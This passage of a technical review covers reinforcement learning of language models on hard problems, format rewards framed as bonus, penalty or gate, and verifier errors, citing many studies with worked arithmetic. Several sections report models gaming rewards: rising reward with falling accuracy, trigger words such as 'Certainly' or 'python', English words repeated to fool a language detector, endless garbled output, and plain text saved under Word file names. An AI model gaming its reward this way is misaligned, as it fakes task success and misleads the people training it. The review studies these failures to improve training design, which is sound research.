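Results in mathematics are less encouraging. Qu and colleagues selected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained the model on these alone or together with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off, solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were instead ones that it solved about 60% of the time, the model ended up solving even fewer of the hard ones.

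Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training improves the model fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, and these improvements can hold back progress on other problems. When they trained on just one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably. They report the effect of a closely related easy problem inconsistently, as a slight speed-up in one place and a slowdown in another. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so difficulty does not explain why the unrelated one did more harm.

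Their own remedy makes the hard problem itself easier. They give the model the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which it succeeds at least once, and train on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. After this training, the model could solve about 13% more of the hard problems without help than after training on the easy-problem mixtures. The easier problem is related to the target by construction, but somebody has to supply the solution.

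Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, have a model write its own bridging problems. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the teacher, writes 64 problems with answers, and another copy trains on them for ten steps. The teacher's reward is the second copy's improvement on real problems that the original model had failed 128 times. Training directly on those real problems gave only marginal gains. With the teacher's problems, pass@1 on the hard part of MATH, a set of competition problems, rose about fourfold and pass@32 about twofold, though from a very low base. The benefit remained even when most of the teacher's answers were wrong, and they conclude that the structure of a question matters more than a correct answer. The method takes a lot of compute, because every judgement of the teacher requires training another model.

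*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) supplies one simpler subproblem for each of 98 mathematics problems that the model had never solved. Each subproblem requires the skill the model seems to lack. Mean accuracy on the original problems rose from 0% to 46.9%, and the model solved 78 of them at least once. Like the Manufactoria and graph experiments, this suggests that an easier problem helps when it uses a skill that the hard one needs.

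### From a permissive reward to a strict one

A model can also get no reward because it fails a requirement other than correctness. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, wanted an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics, science and programming problems while reasoning in Japanese. Training had three stages:

1. *Supervised warm start:* the model imitated worked solutions translated into Japanese, and Jinnai stopped before it had fully learned them.
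2. *Permissive reward:* GRPO gave separate credit for using the reasoning tags, reasoning in Japanese, and answering correctly.
3. *Strict reward:* the answer had to be correct and in a box.

The average reward fell below zero when the strict stage began, because the new rule rejected answers that the permissive one had accepted. The reward then recovered. The finished model reasoned in Japanese on every test, including those with English instructions. Its accuracy was competitive with that of English-reasoning models on most English tests but lower on several Japanese ones.

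Even with the permissive reward, an average of 58% of batches had no variation in reward without the supervised warm start, with a peak of 78%. With the warm start, the share stayed below 7%. Partial credit for reasoning in Japanese is useless if no rollout is in Japanese. Jinnai saw this most clearly with the original Qwen-3-8B, which lacked the extra Japanese pretraining that the main model received. After the same warm start and 15,000 steps of permissive training, only 6 of its 192 reasoning traces contained any Japanese, and those appeared only when the problem asked for Japanese. The number had been the same after 4,000 steps. The main model switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps.

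The evidence for the permissive stage itself is weaker. Jinnai says most batches gave no signal under the strict reward alone, but the reported measurements compare permissive training with and without the supervised warm start. They do not show how strict training would have performed directly after the warm start.

The model also began 84.8% of its reasoning traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, a strange pattern that seems to be left over from the permissive stage. Jinnai suspects that the question was an easy way to meet the ten-token minimum in the format part of the reward.

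### Why the same schedule did nothing for contest programs

The schedule that made HAS learnable brought no gain in Li and colleagues' code-generation experiments, where pass-rate training followed by a binary reward matched a binary reward throughout. The most obvious difference is that their model could already solve many of the problems, so it had groups with both correct and incorrect solutions and could learn from the binary reward without a warm-up.

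A warm-up may still save time in such cases. On REGEX, where the 4B model had a small but non-zero success rate, 100 steps of pass-rate training made the later binary training faster and steadier. This fits Li and colleagues' GRPO runs, where the pass-rate reward had an early lead but later lost it.

But the starting success rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the contest set also contained hundreds of problems that no run solved, and a pass-rate reward throughout did not help the model solve more of them than a binary one did. The make-up of the training set probably matters too. The HAS problems all need the same method with different colours, so one success can help with hundreds of others, and the model went through the whole set about 29 times during the 450-step plateau. Contest problems often need unrelated ideas, so a lucky success on one may teach the model little about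 the next, and each problem came up only about 14 times in Li and colleagues' runs. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about large mixed collections, where the model may meet any single hard problem too seldom to get past the plateau.

The pass rate may also have tracked progress better on HAS than on contest programs, where Li and colleagues used a probe and found the two almost unrelated. Nobody has run that probe on HAS, but the warm-up must have moved the model closer to correct programs there, because binary training failed without the warm-up and succeeded after it.

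## Format rules in the reward and what strict ones do to training

A verifier can only mark an answer it can find, so nearly every training run has some rule about output format. The rule may require a box around the final answer, tags around the reasoning, or a tool call that a program can read. Enforcing it strictly can lower the reward, as happened in Jinnai's Japanese-reasoning run.

In some published experiments, strict format rules ruined training, while in others they were needed to keep it stable. These results conflict partly because researchers use the term "format reward" for rules that affect the update quite differently.

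### Bonus, penalty and gate

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let f be 1 if the output follows the format and 0 if it doesn't. The rule can enter the reward as

- a *bonus*: reward = c + b × f, where b is the size of the bonus (DeepSeek-R1 used 1)
- a *penalty*: reward = c if the format is right and −1 if it is wrong, whatever the answer
- a *gate*: reward = c × f

The penalty here replaces the reward for correctness. If the code instead subtracts 1 for a violation, the reward is c − (1 − f), or c + f − 1. This is the same as adding a bonus of 1 for following the format, except for the constant −1, which disappears when GRPO or RLOO subtracts the group mean.

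Suppose a model reasons correctly 60% of the time and formats its output correctly 30% of the time, independently. In a large group with exactly these proportions, GRPO gives the following advantages:

| Rollout | Share | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 1 | Penalty of −1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted | 18% | 0.96 | 1.64 | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| Right, unformatted | 42% | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.61 | −0.47 |
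| Wrong, formatted | 12% | −1.08 | 0.15 | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 28% | −1.28 | −1.34 | −0.61 | −0.47 |

With the small bonus, the sign of every advantage depends only on whether the answer is correct. With a bonus of 1, a right answer in the wrong format earns the same reward as a wrong answer in the right format. The gate also gives these two the same reward, but training then makes both less probable. The penalty is harsher still, because training makes wrong answers in the right format more probable and right answers in the wrong format less probable.

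### What a gate costs

The gate rewards only 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of rollouts. Another 42% are correct but earn nothing, so just over half of the rollouts that score zero are correct. The gate also makes the signal sparser. In groups of eight, the chance that all rewards are equal rises from under 2% to about 20%. On a harder problem that the model solves 5% of the time, it rises from 66% to 89%.

This loss shrinks if the model learns the format. If p is the success rate and q is the rate of correct formatting, the average reward under a gate is p × q. When p is 60% and q is 30%, one more percentage point of correct formatting adds 0.6 points to the average reward, while one more point of accuracy adds only 0.3, so training gains more from improving the format at first. Once the model formats 90% of its outputs correctly, 54% of rollouts earn the reward, compared with 60% without the gate. But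 if the model solves only 1% of problems, one more point of correct formatting adds just 0.01 points, so the model can barely learn the format from a gated reward.

The assumption of independence may also understate the harm the gate does. A long solution is more likely to hit the token limit before the model closes its tags or writes its boxed answer. If the model's hardest problems require long solutions, the gate will reject a larger share of its correct solutions to them.

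### A small bonus in an all-wrong group

Designers often keep the bonus small so that correctness matters more. Under GRPO this works only when the group contains a correct answer. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and four of them earn a format bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.05 and so is the standard deviation, which gives

- (0.1 − 0.05)/0.05 = +1 for each formatted rollout
- (0 − 0.05)/0.05 = −1 for each unformatted one

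These are the same advantages that four right and four wrong answers would get under a binary reward, and a bonus of any other size would give the same result. RLOO keeps the scale of the reward, so a formatted rollout gets an advantage of 0.1 − 0.3/7, or about 0.06, which is a tenth of what a correct answer would get in the binary case.

The small format bonus works as intended when one of the eight rollouts is both right and formatted. If three of the seven wrong answers are formatted, GRPO assigns an advantage of 2.62 to the right answer, −0.21 to each formatted wrong answer and −0.50 to each unformatted one. The update still suppresses every wrong answer, but the formatted ones less.

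*Structure Over Scale* (2026) caps the format reward, a typical safeguard whose stated purpose is to prevent reward hacking. A response gets 0.375 for closing the reasoning tag and 0.375 for writing something after it, so the format reward is always less than the 1.0 for a correct answer. However, with GRPO's normalization, the cap makes no difference when every answer in a group is wrong.

### Perfect format, no correct answers

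On hard problems, a format reward can lead to a run that learns nothing except the format. Suppose a model solves none of its training problems but uses the required tags half the time. Under DeepSeek-R1's sum of accuracy and format rewards, the average reward starts at 0.5 and climbs towards 1 as the model learns the tags. The rising reward looks like progress, but accuracy stays at zero. Once every rollout has the tags, all rewards in a group are equal, so the updates stop.

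Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises gating the reward on correctness when a model exploits a reward with several parts. Applied to format, such a gate would give the bonus only to correct answers. That would prevent the misleading rise in reward, but it wouldn't help the model solve anything. Every reward in an all-wrong group would be zero, so the model would still need easier problems, a warm start or some other route to its first success. Anyone who keeps an ungated bonus should at least plot accuracy and format separately.

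Learning the format first can be useful. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that training with a format-only reward matched training with a correctness reward for about 15 steps before progress stalled. The format bonus becomes a problem when no other part of the reward can drive further improvement once the model has learned the format.

### A penalty for unboxed answers

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a binary reward that had no format rule with a reward that gave −1 to any response that broke the format, for example by leaving the final answer unboxed. They applied GRPO directly to base models, which have had no training in following instructions, using about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems and eight rollouts per problem.

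With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't follow the format well at the start, so many correct attempts are penalized. They show the comparison only as curves.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and boxes its answer 20% of the time, independently. Under the penalty, 2% of rollouts earn 1, 18% earn 0 and 80% earn −1. The GRPO advantages are about 3.87 for right boxed answers, 1.70 for wrong boxed answers and −0.48 for unboxed answers. Wrong boxed answers are nine times as common as right ones, so they receive about 80% of the total positive advantage, and the model mostly learns to box its answers. With a gate, only right boxed answers would have a positive advantage.

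Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain. Later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter, yet it had followed the format from the start, so rejected answers can't have been common early on. But if one of eight right answers in a group lacked a box, that rollout would get an advantage of −2.65, whereas without the format rule the group would produce no update. A gate would have the same effect in such a group. If longer solutions more often lack a box, these updates would favour short ones. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

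They also tried teaching Mistral-Small-24B to follow instructions before reinforcement learning by having it imitate worked solutions, from a set of about 15,000, for 100 or 500 steps. The model started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the untouched base model but ended with lower accuracy, and more imitation lowered the final accuracy further. The solutions were short, so the model may have learned to keep its reasoning brief as well as to follow the format.

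### A penalty on every turn

An agent that works over several turns can break the format in any of them. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the agent writes a summary of what it knows, and the program deletes most of the older text. The agent must use the right tags for its summary, search query and final answer. In one run, any misuse of the tags ended the turn with a reward of −1.

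The penalty sped up learning but led to a worse agent. On tasks that combined two questions, the agent trained with the penalty scored 0.466, while the one trained without it scored 0.709. Each question was worth one point for an exact match with the reference answer, so the agents answered about 23% and 35% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the penalty taught the syntax quickly but kept the agent from exploring better ways to reason.

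The better run also had a format rule, which set the score to 0 if the tags didn't match or the number of answers differed from the number of questions. The experiment therefore compares a penalty with something close to a gate, so it is evidence against the extra penalty but not against requiring the format.

A penalty for format errors can discourage searching because each search is another chance to make one. Suppose an agent would score 0.5 on average if it answered now, and a search has a 10% chance of a format error that ends the attempt. If an error scores 0, searching improves the expected reward only when the average score after an error-free search is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If an error scores −1, that average must be above (0.5 + 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.67.

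Something similar happened even without the penalty. In the first 50 steps, only about 55% of the agent's actions were valid. Around step 150 it began to search much less while its reward kept rising, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may have been a way to avoid format errors. After step 200 it searched more again, and its reward rose faster. They don't report how the penalized agent's behavior changed over training, but its longest text averaged 515 tokens, compared with 640 for the other agent. Because the program keeps deleting old text, this difference suggests shorter summaries, but not necessarily fewer searches.

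### Training without a format reward

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that a format reward is unnecessary. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, using PPO, a binary reward and 64 rollouts per problem. The base models often produced the right format from the start, and both soon did so almost always.

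The reward had no separate format term, but the verifier checked only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else earned 0. The prompt made this requirement easy to meet by specifying where to put the answer and supplying the opening reasoning tag.

This is the favourable case in the gate arithmetic, because the format rate is high at the start and success is frequent enough to reinforce it. Hu and colleagues report better results than DeepSeek's comparable 32B model with a tenth of the training steps. The two projects also used different algorithms and data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the format rule. Hu and colleagues' warning that complicated rewards leave more room for reward hacking is reasonable, but it comes from preliminary experiments that they don't describe in detail.

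### Formats that the task depends on

For some tasks the format is part of the method. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, trained Llama models to answer factual questions by imitating a search engine. The model writes a query between one pair of tags, recalls the "search result" from memory between another pair, and continues until it can answer. The reward has four levels:

| | Format followed | Format broken |
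|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained using GRPO with five rollouts per question, both did better on all six benchmarks when the reward included the format part. Without it, their responses grew drastically longer.

This supports using a format reward, but not a strict one. The four levels equal 0.9c + 0.1f, which is equivalent under GRPO to a format bonus of about 0.11 on a correctness reward of 1, so a right answer in the wrong format loses very little. The small weight may still have been enough to teach the format, because GRPO turns the bonus into full-sized advantages in groups with no right answer. At a success rate of 25%, these make up about 24% of groups of five. This seems to have helped here, since the models also succeeded often enough to learn from their right answers.

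In these runs, the training program also used the tags to find the recalled "search results" and exclude them from the update. If a model omitted the tags, the update would include this text. Fan and colleagues found separately that excluding it improves results, so the format reward may have helped partly by keeping it out.

Tool-using agents need correct formatting even more directly, because a program can't run a malformed call. In *Agent World Model* (2026), agents trained with a format reward at each step soon made few format errors. Agents trained without it still made format errors in more than 20% of their actions after 50 steps of GRPO, and their task completion levelled off below 40%. The format reward also cut the average time per rollout by about 27%.

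A format reward doesn't always make a clear difference, even for search agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared exact match, partial credit for overlapping words, and partial credit plus a format reward, with three random seeds each. The version with the format reward did best on two seeds and partial credit alone did best on the third, so a single seed could have supported either conclusion. Exact match came last on all three seeds, but in an earlier pilot with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the version with the format reward came last.

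### Closing a loophole

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters, the largest in this group of experiments. They chose their format rule by testing two versions of it on a model with 104 billion parameters.

The loose rule required only the tags around the reasoning. Under this rule, responses grew rapidly longer while the reward stayed flat. The model was adding garbled text after its answer and never stopping. The strict rule required tags around both the reasoning and the answer, followed immediately by the token that ends the output. This prevented the runaway growth, and every training stage of both models used the strict rule.

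The trillion-parameter model, trained with the strict rule, reached 84.2% on AIME 2026 after its first stage of reinforcement learning. A model of that size can therefore get strong results under a strict rule. But it was never trained with the loose rule, so its score doesn't show how much the strict rule helped.

It is also unclear whether the strict rule was a bonus or a gate. The formula adds 1 for accuracy and 1 for format, but Tang and colleagues also write that only properly ended rollouts receive any credit, which would make the rule a gate.

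The loose reward gave garbled text neither a penalty nor a bonus, so the push towards length probably came from another part of the training recipe. The first stage summed the update over all tokens without dividing by response length, so a long rollout counted for more than a short one with the same advantage. In a separate comparison on the 104B model, this setting made responses much longer, while dividing by length kept their length flat. A team that divides by length may therefore have less need for an end-token rule.

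*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a gate against a different loophole. Its agents have to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents, and a simulated user grades the contents against a list of criteria. An agent could write plain text, save it under a Word file name and still earn partial credit. The gate gives zero to any missing or malformed file before the grading starts:

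reward = (1 if the file is valid, otherwise 0) × graded score

When Gemma4-E4B-IT trained without the gate, its reward collapsed after step 40 and its outputs became much more random. With the gate, its reward rose steadily. The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had found a shortcut to reward should have received more of it.

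A strict rule can also keep a model from slowly drifting away from the required format. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that a strict verifier kept Qwen3-4B using boxed answers without lowering its accuracy.

### Loopholes and sound reasoning

These results suggest that a strict rule helps when it closes a loophole, such as endless text or an invalid file, and hurts when it rejects sound reasoning, as the box penalty probably did with Llama. Open-Reasoner-Zero fits this pattern too, because its models soon learned to put their answers where the verifier checked for them. But *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two results that the pattern doesn't explain.

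The models had 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 8,523 competition problems, with groups of eight rollouts. Each problem came with one of at least 13 prompt templates. Some asked for tagged reasoning, some for free-form solutions and some for an explicit check of the answer. The reward was a binary accuracy score plus a format score from 0 to 1 that depended on the template. For tagged templates, the scoring program usually gave a fraction of a point for each required tag that appeared exactly once, without checking the order of the tags.

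They also tried a stricter format score that required fewer than 70 characters (about a dozen words) after the final boxed answer, to stop the model from continuing with gibberish. Tang and colleagues addressed much the same problem with their end token, but this length limit could trigger early collapse and substantially lower accuracy.

The details of the rule may explain the difference. The program counted characters after the last box, so a model could write gibberish, repeat its boxed answer at the end and still earn the point, while a correct solution with two closing sentences after the box could lose it. Checking for an end token shows directly whether the model has stopped. Lu and colleagues don't analyse how the collapse happened, and their models were also far smaller than the 104B one.

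In the other result, removing the format scores hurt training. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same varied templates collapsed at about step 1,500 without the scores. When they were included, accuracy was higher throughout and training lasted for more than 2,000 steps. The tags did not close any obvious loophole, and a free-form solution could be just as sound. Lu and colleagues found that without the scores, the model ignored the format instructions and always wrote free-form solutions. They believe that varied formats stabilize training by keeping the model from overfitting to one template.

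Varying the templates also had limits. Those that required an explicit check slightly lowered the accuracy of a distilled 1.5B reasoning model, whose reasoning already contained frequent self-doubt, so they were removed for that model. Requiring a check prescribes part of the reasoning as well as where to write the answer.

The distinction also fails to explain *MEM1*. Neither of its runs rewarded malformed output, and the one that penalized it more heavily did worse. The clearest failures in *MEM1* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* share the −1 penalty, which ranks a right answer in the wrong format below a wrong answer in the right one. A gate never produces that ranking, and several of the successful runs used gates or something close to them. This explanation also has an exception, because the 70-character rule was a bonus and still led to collapse.

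None of these experiments compares the same rule as a bonus, a penalty and a gate in the reward, with everything else fixed. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the rule's content and how much from its form in the reward.

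## Correct answers that a strict checker rejects

A model can follow every format rule, give the right answer and still receive no reward. For example, if the reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5) and the model's box contains k < −5, a program that compares them may find no match even though they mean the same thing. This is a *false negative*, in which the verifier rejects a correct answer, as opposed to a *false positive*, in which it accepts a wrong one. A format gate also withholds reward from correct answers, but it does so by design.

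### What a matcher misses

For mathematics, a rule-based verifier takes the text in the box, tidies it and compares it with the reference as a string, a number or an algebraic expression. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, sorted the correct answers that one popular verifier, Prime Verifier, rejects. Typical mismatches are:

| Reference | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Notation |
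| 18.8° | 18.8 | Missing unit |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 | Added labels |
| 2^(−2/3), 8 | 8, 1/∛4 | Order and form |
| A stopped clock shows the correct time more often. | stopped | Wording |

The strict checker most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the reference contained words. Some cases are debatable. For example, the same list counts 85.71 as correct when the reference is 600/7, but a teacher who wanted an exact value would mark it wrong.

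Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four answers to each of about 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 boxed answers. Two other language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct, and a hand check of 200 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. If the verifier accepted nearly all the other responses, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers.

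*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based verifiers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers across four sets of training problems. The rate was 22% on one of the harder sets, and it tended to be higher for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct.

Many rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four verifiers. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With the default setting of Math-Verify, a widely used library, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates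 in training.

### What repairing the rejections gained

Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 12 passes over 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts per problem. False negatives made up about 20% of all rollouts. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language-model judges did so for only 35%. So for about 15% of the problems, the model had produced at least one correct answer and Prime Verifier had rejected all of its correct answers.

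Their repair, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to recognize equivalent answers. It gives a second opinion only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, which adds about 6% to the time per step. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
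| MATH500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The averages rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers to them. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the mathematics model. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems that were prone to false negatives, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set.

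However, the three standard tests put TinyV at a disadvantage. Prime Verifier graded them, and a model trained on Prime Verifier's verdicts has been rewarded for writing answers that verifier accepts. HardVerify-Math removes this advantage because language models graded it.

### Random errors shrink the signal

How much should such errors matter? The simplest case is a verifier that errs at random. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer earns 1, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct answer earns 0. Suppose neither depends on how the answer looks. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

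average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

A wrong answer earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a, which every rollout shares, and leaves

average advantage = (1 − a − b) × (c − success rate)

The average update therefore points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, but is scaled down to 1 − a − b times the size.

If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 30% of correct ones (b = 0.3), then correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. The overall mean is 0.25. The average advantages are therefore 0.45 for correct answers and −0.15 for wrong ones, which is 0.6 times their values under a perfect verifier (0.75 and −0.25).

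GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. In a large group, a correct rollout gets these average advantages:

| Verifier | Success rate 25% | Success rate 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 1.22 | 0.50 |

The factor is 0.8 in both noisy rows, but on hard problems false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do, because there are more wrong answers to accept. On easy problems, false negatives weaken it more.

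Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the factor by deliberately corrupting a verifier's verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and five runs per setting. The model's pass@1 was about 12.8% before training.

| False positives | False negatives | 1 − a − b | Final pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
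| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

When the verifier accepted correct and wrong programs at the same rate, the model barely improved. When it accepted wrong programs more often than correct ones, training destroyed the model's ability. The model still learned from a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs, and it learned more than it did from one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. This difference may arise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a success rate of 13%, the GRPO signal is more than twice as strong with the first verifier as with the second.

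In their theory, random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as the factor is positive. The runs were too short to confirm this. The theory assumes no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a lower level because the weakened reward counters less of the pull toward the reference model, and longer training does not close the gap.

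### Errors that a model can learn to avoid or trigger

Real verifiers make *systematic* errors, which depend on something in the output, so training can change how often they occur. For example, Math-Verify's default setting may reject an answer with a full stop every time and accept the same answer without one.

Suppose a verifier accepts fractions and rejects decimals. In a group with correct answers of both kinds, the update reinforces the fractions and suppresses the decimals, so the model shifts to fractions and the false-negative rate falls. If the verifier instead systematically accepts certain wrong answers, the update reinforces whatever triggers the undeserved reward, and the false-positive rate rises. If that rate reaches 100%, all answers in a group receive the same reward and learning stops. Error rates measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to error rates during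 training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps of 64 problems, with four rollouts each. Pass@1 on 500 new problems, in percent, was:

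| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Rejects outputs with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Rejects outputs without one | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Capped |
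| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Capped |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Destroyed |

The two rules about displayed formulas imitate a verifier that can't read some layouts. In the first of these runs, the model initially lost reward for correct answers, then stopped using the rejected layout and nearly caught up with error-free training. This harmed OLMo far less than rejecting half of its correct answers at random, because a model can't learn to avoid random rejections. However, two of the OLMo runs described as delayed were still 9 to 14 points behind when training ended.

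In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every output that a language detector classified as English, so nearly all correct answers earned no reward at first. Once the models began producing outputs that passed, the false-negative rate dropped quickly and accuracy rose, though later than with the milder rules. The false negatives still taught the models unwanted behavior. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that fooled the detector.

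This recovery depends on the model sometimes producing an output that the verifier accepts, just as Jinnai's models had to write some Japanese before training could reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model learns nothing from those problems. Some of the rejections that Xu and colleagues found may be of this kind. One problem needs an interval, another a unit and a third a full sentence, so the model can't avoid every rejection by learning a single format. The false-negative rate stayed high throughout training.

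By contrast, when the verifier accepted answers within a tolerance, the false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, and the models had little left to learn from. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did even more harm, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. This rule probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

Whether a trigger word capped learning or destroyed it depended on what came with the word. With "Certainly", the models wrote the word and then mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", they wrote code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this by the average true advantage, before training, of the outputs that contain a phrase. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers:

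- "to the result" was common and went with correct answers, and the final accuracy was 68%.
- "reason step by" was about as common but went with wrong answers. The model ended up repeating its instructions, with an accuracy of 2%.
- "let me verify" also went with wrong answers but was rarer. The model never took it up and reached 89%.

The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model, but the exact outcome depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that error did no harm, but accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, where it levelled off. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, neither model exploited it. These results come from one artificial task with deliberately simple errors.

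### How far the results agree

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly conclude that an error's effect depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce it, not on how often it occurs at the start. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives cause plateaus or collapse if the model can trigger them, and do limited harm otherwise. In one comparison they cite, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

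The studies agree less about how much random error a model can tolerate. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the factor there is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of that to a fixed training budget, a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the lack of a limit on update size. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

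They leave open whether a designer should prioritize avoiding false positives or maximizing 1 − a − b, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a strict matcher rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, while a lenient matcher rejects 4% and accepts 8%. Then 1 − a − b is 0.85 for the strict matcher and 0.88 for the lenient one, so the lenient matcher looks slightly better. But if the model can learn which wrong answers the lenient matcher accepts, that 8% will grow during training. The strict matcher's errors are more likely to shrink or stay the same.

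### Choosing a matcher

For exact answers, a strict matcher is the safer starting point. A designer can keep it from rejecting many correct answers, without accepting more wrong ones, by stripping spaces and final punctuation and ignoring the order of a set of solutions. The prompt can also state the expected form and units.

Numerical tolerance is riskier. One verifier in Xin's audit accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, even though such answers are wrong for a counting problem. It rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000. A 0.01% tolerance also held back Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on decimal sums.

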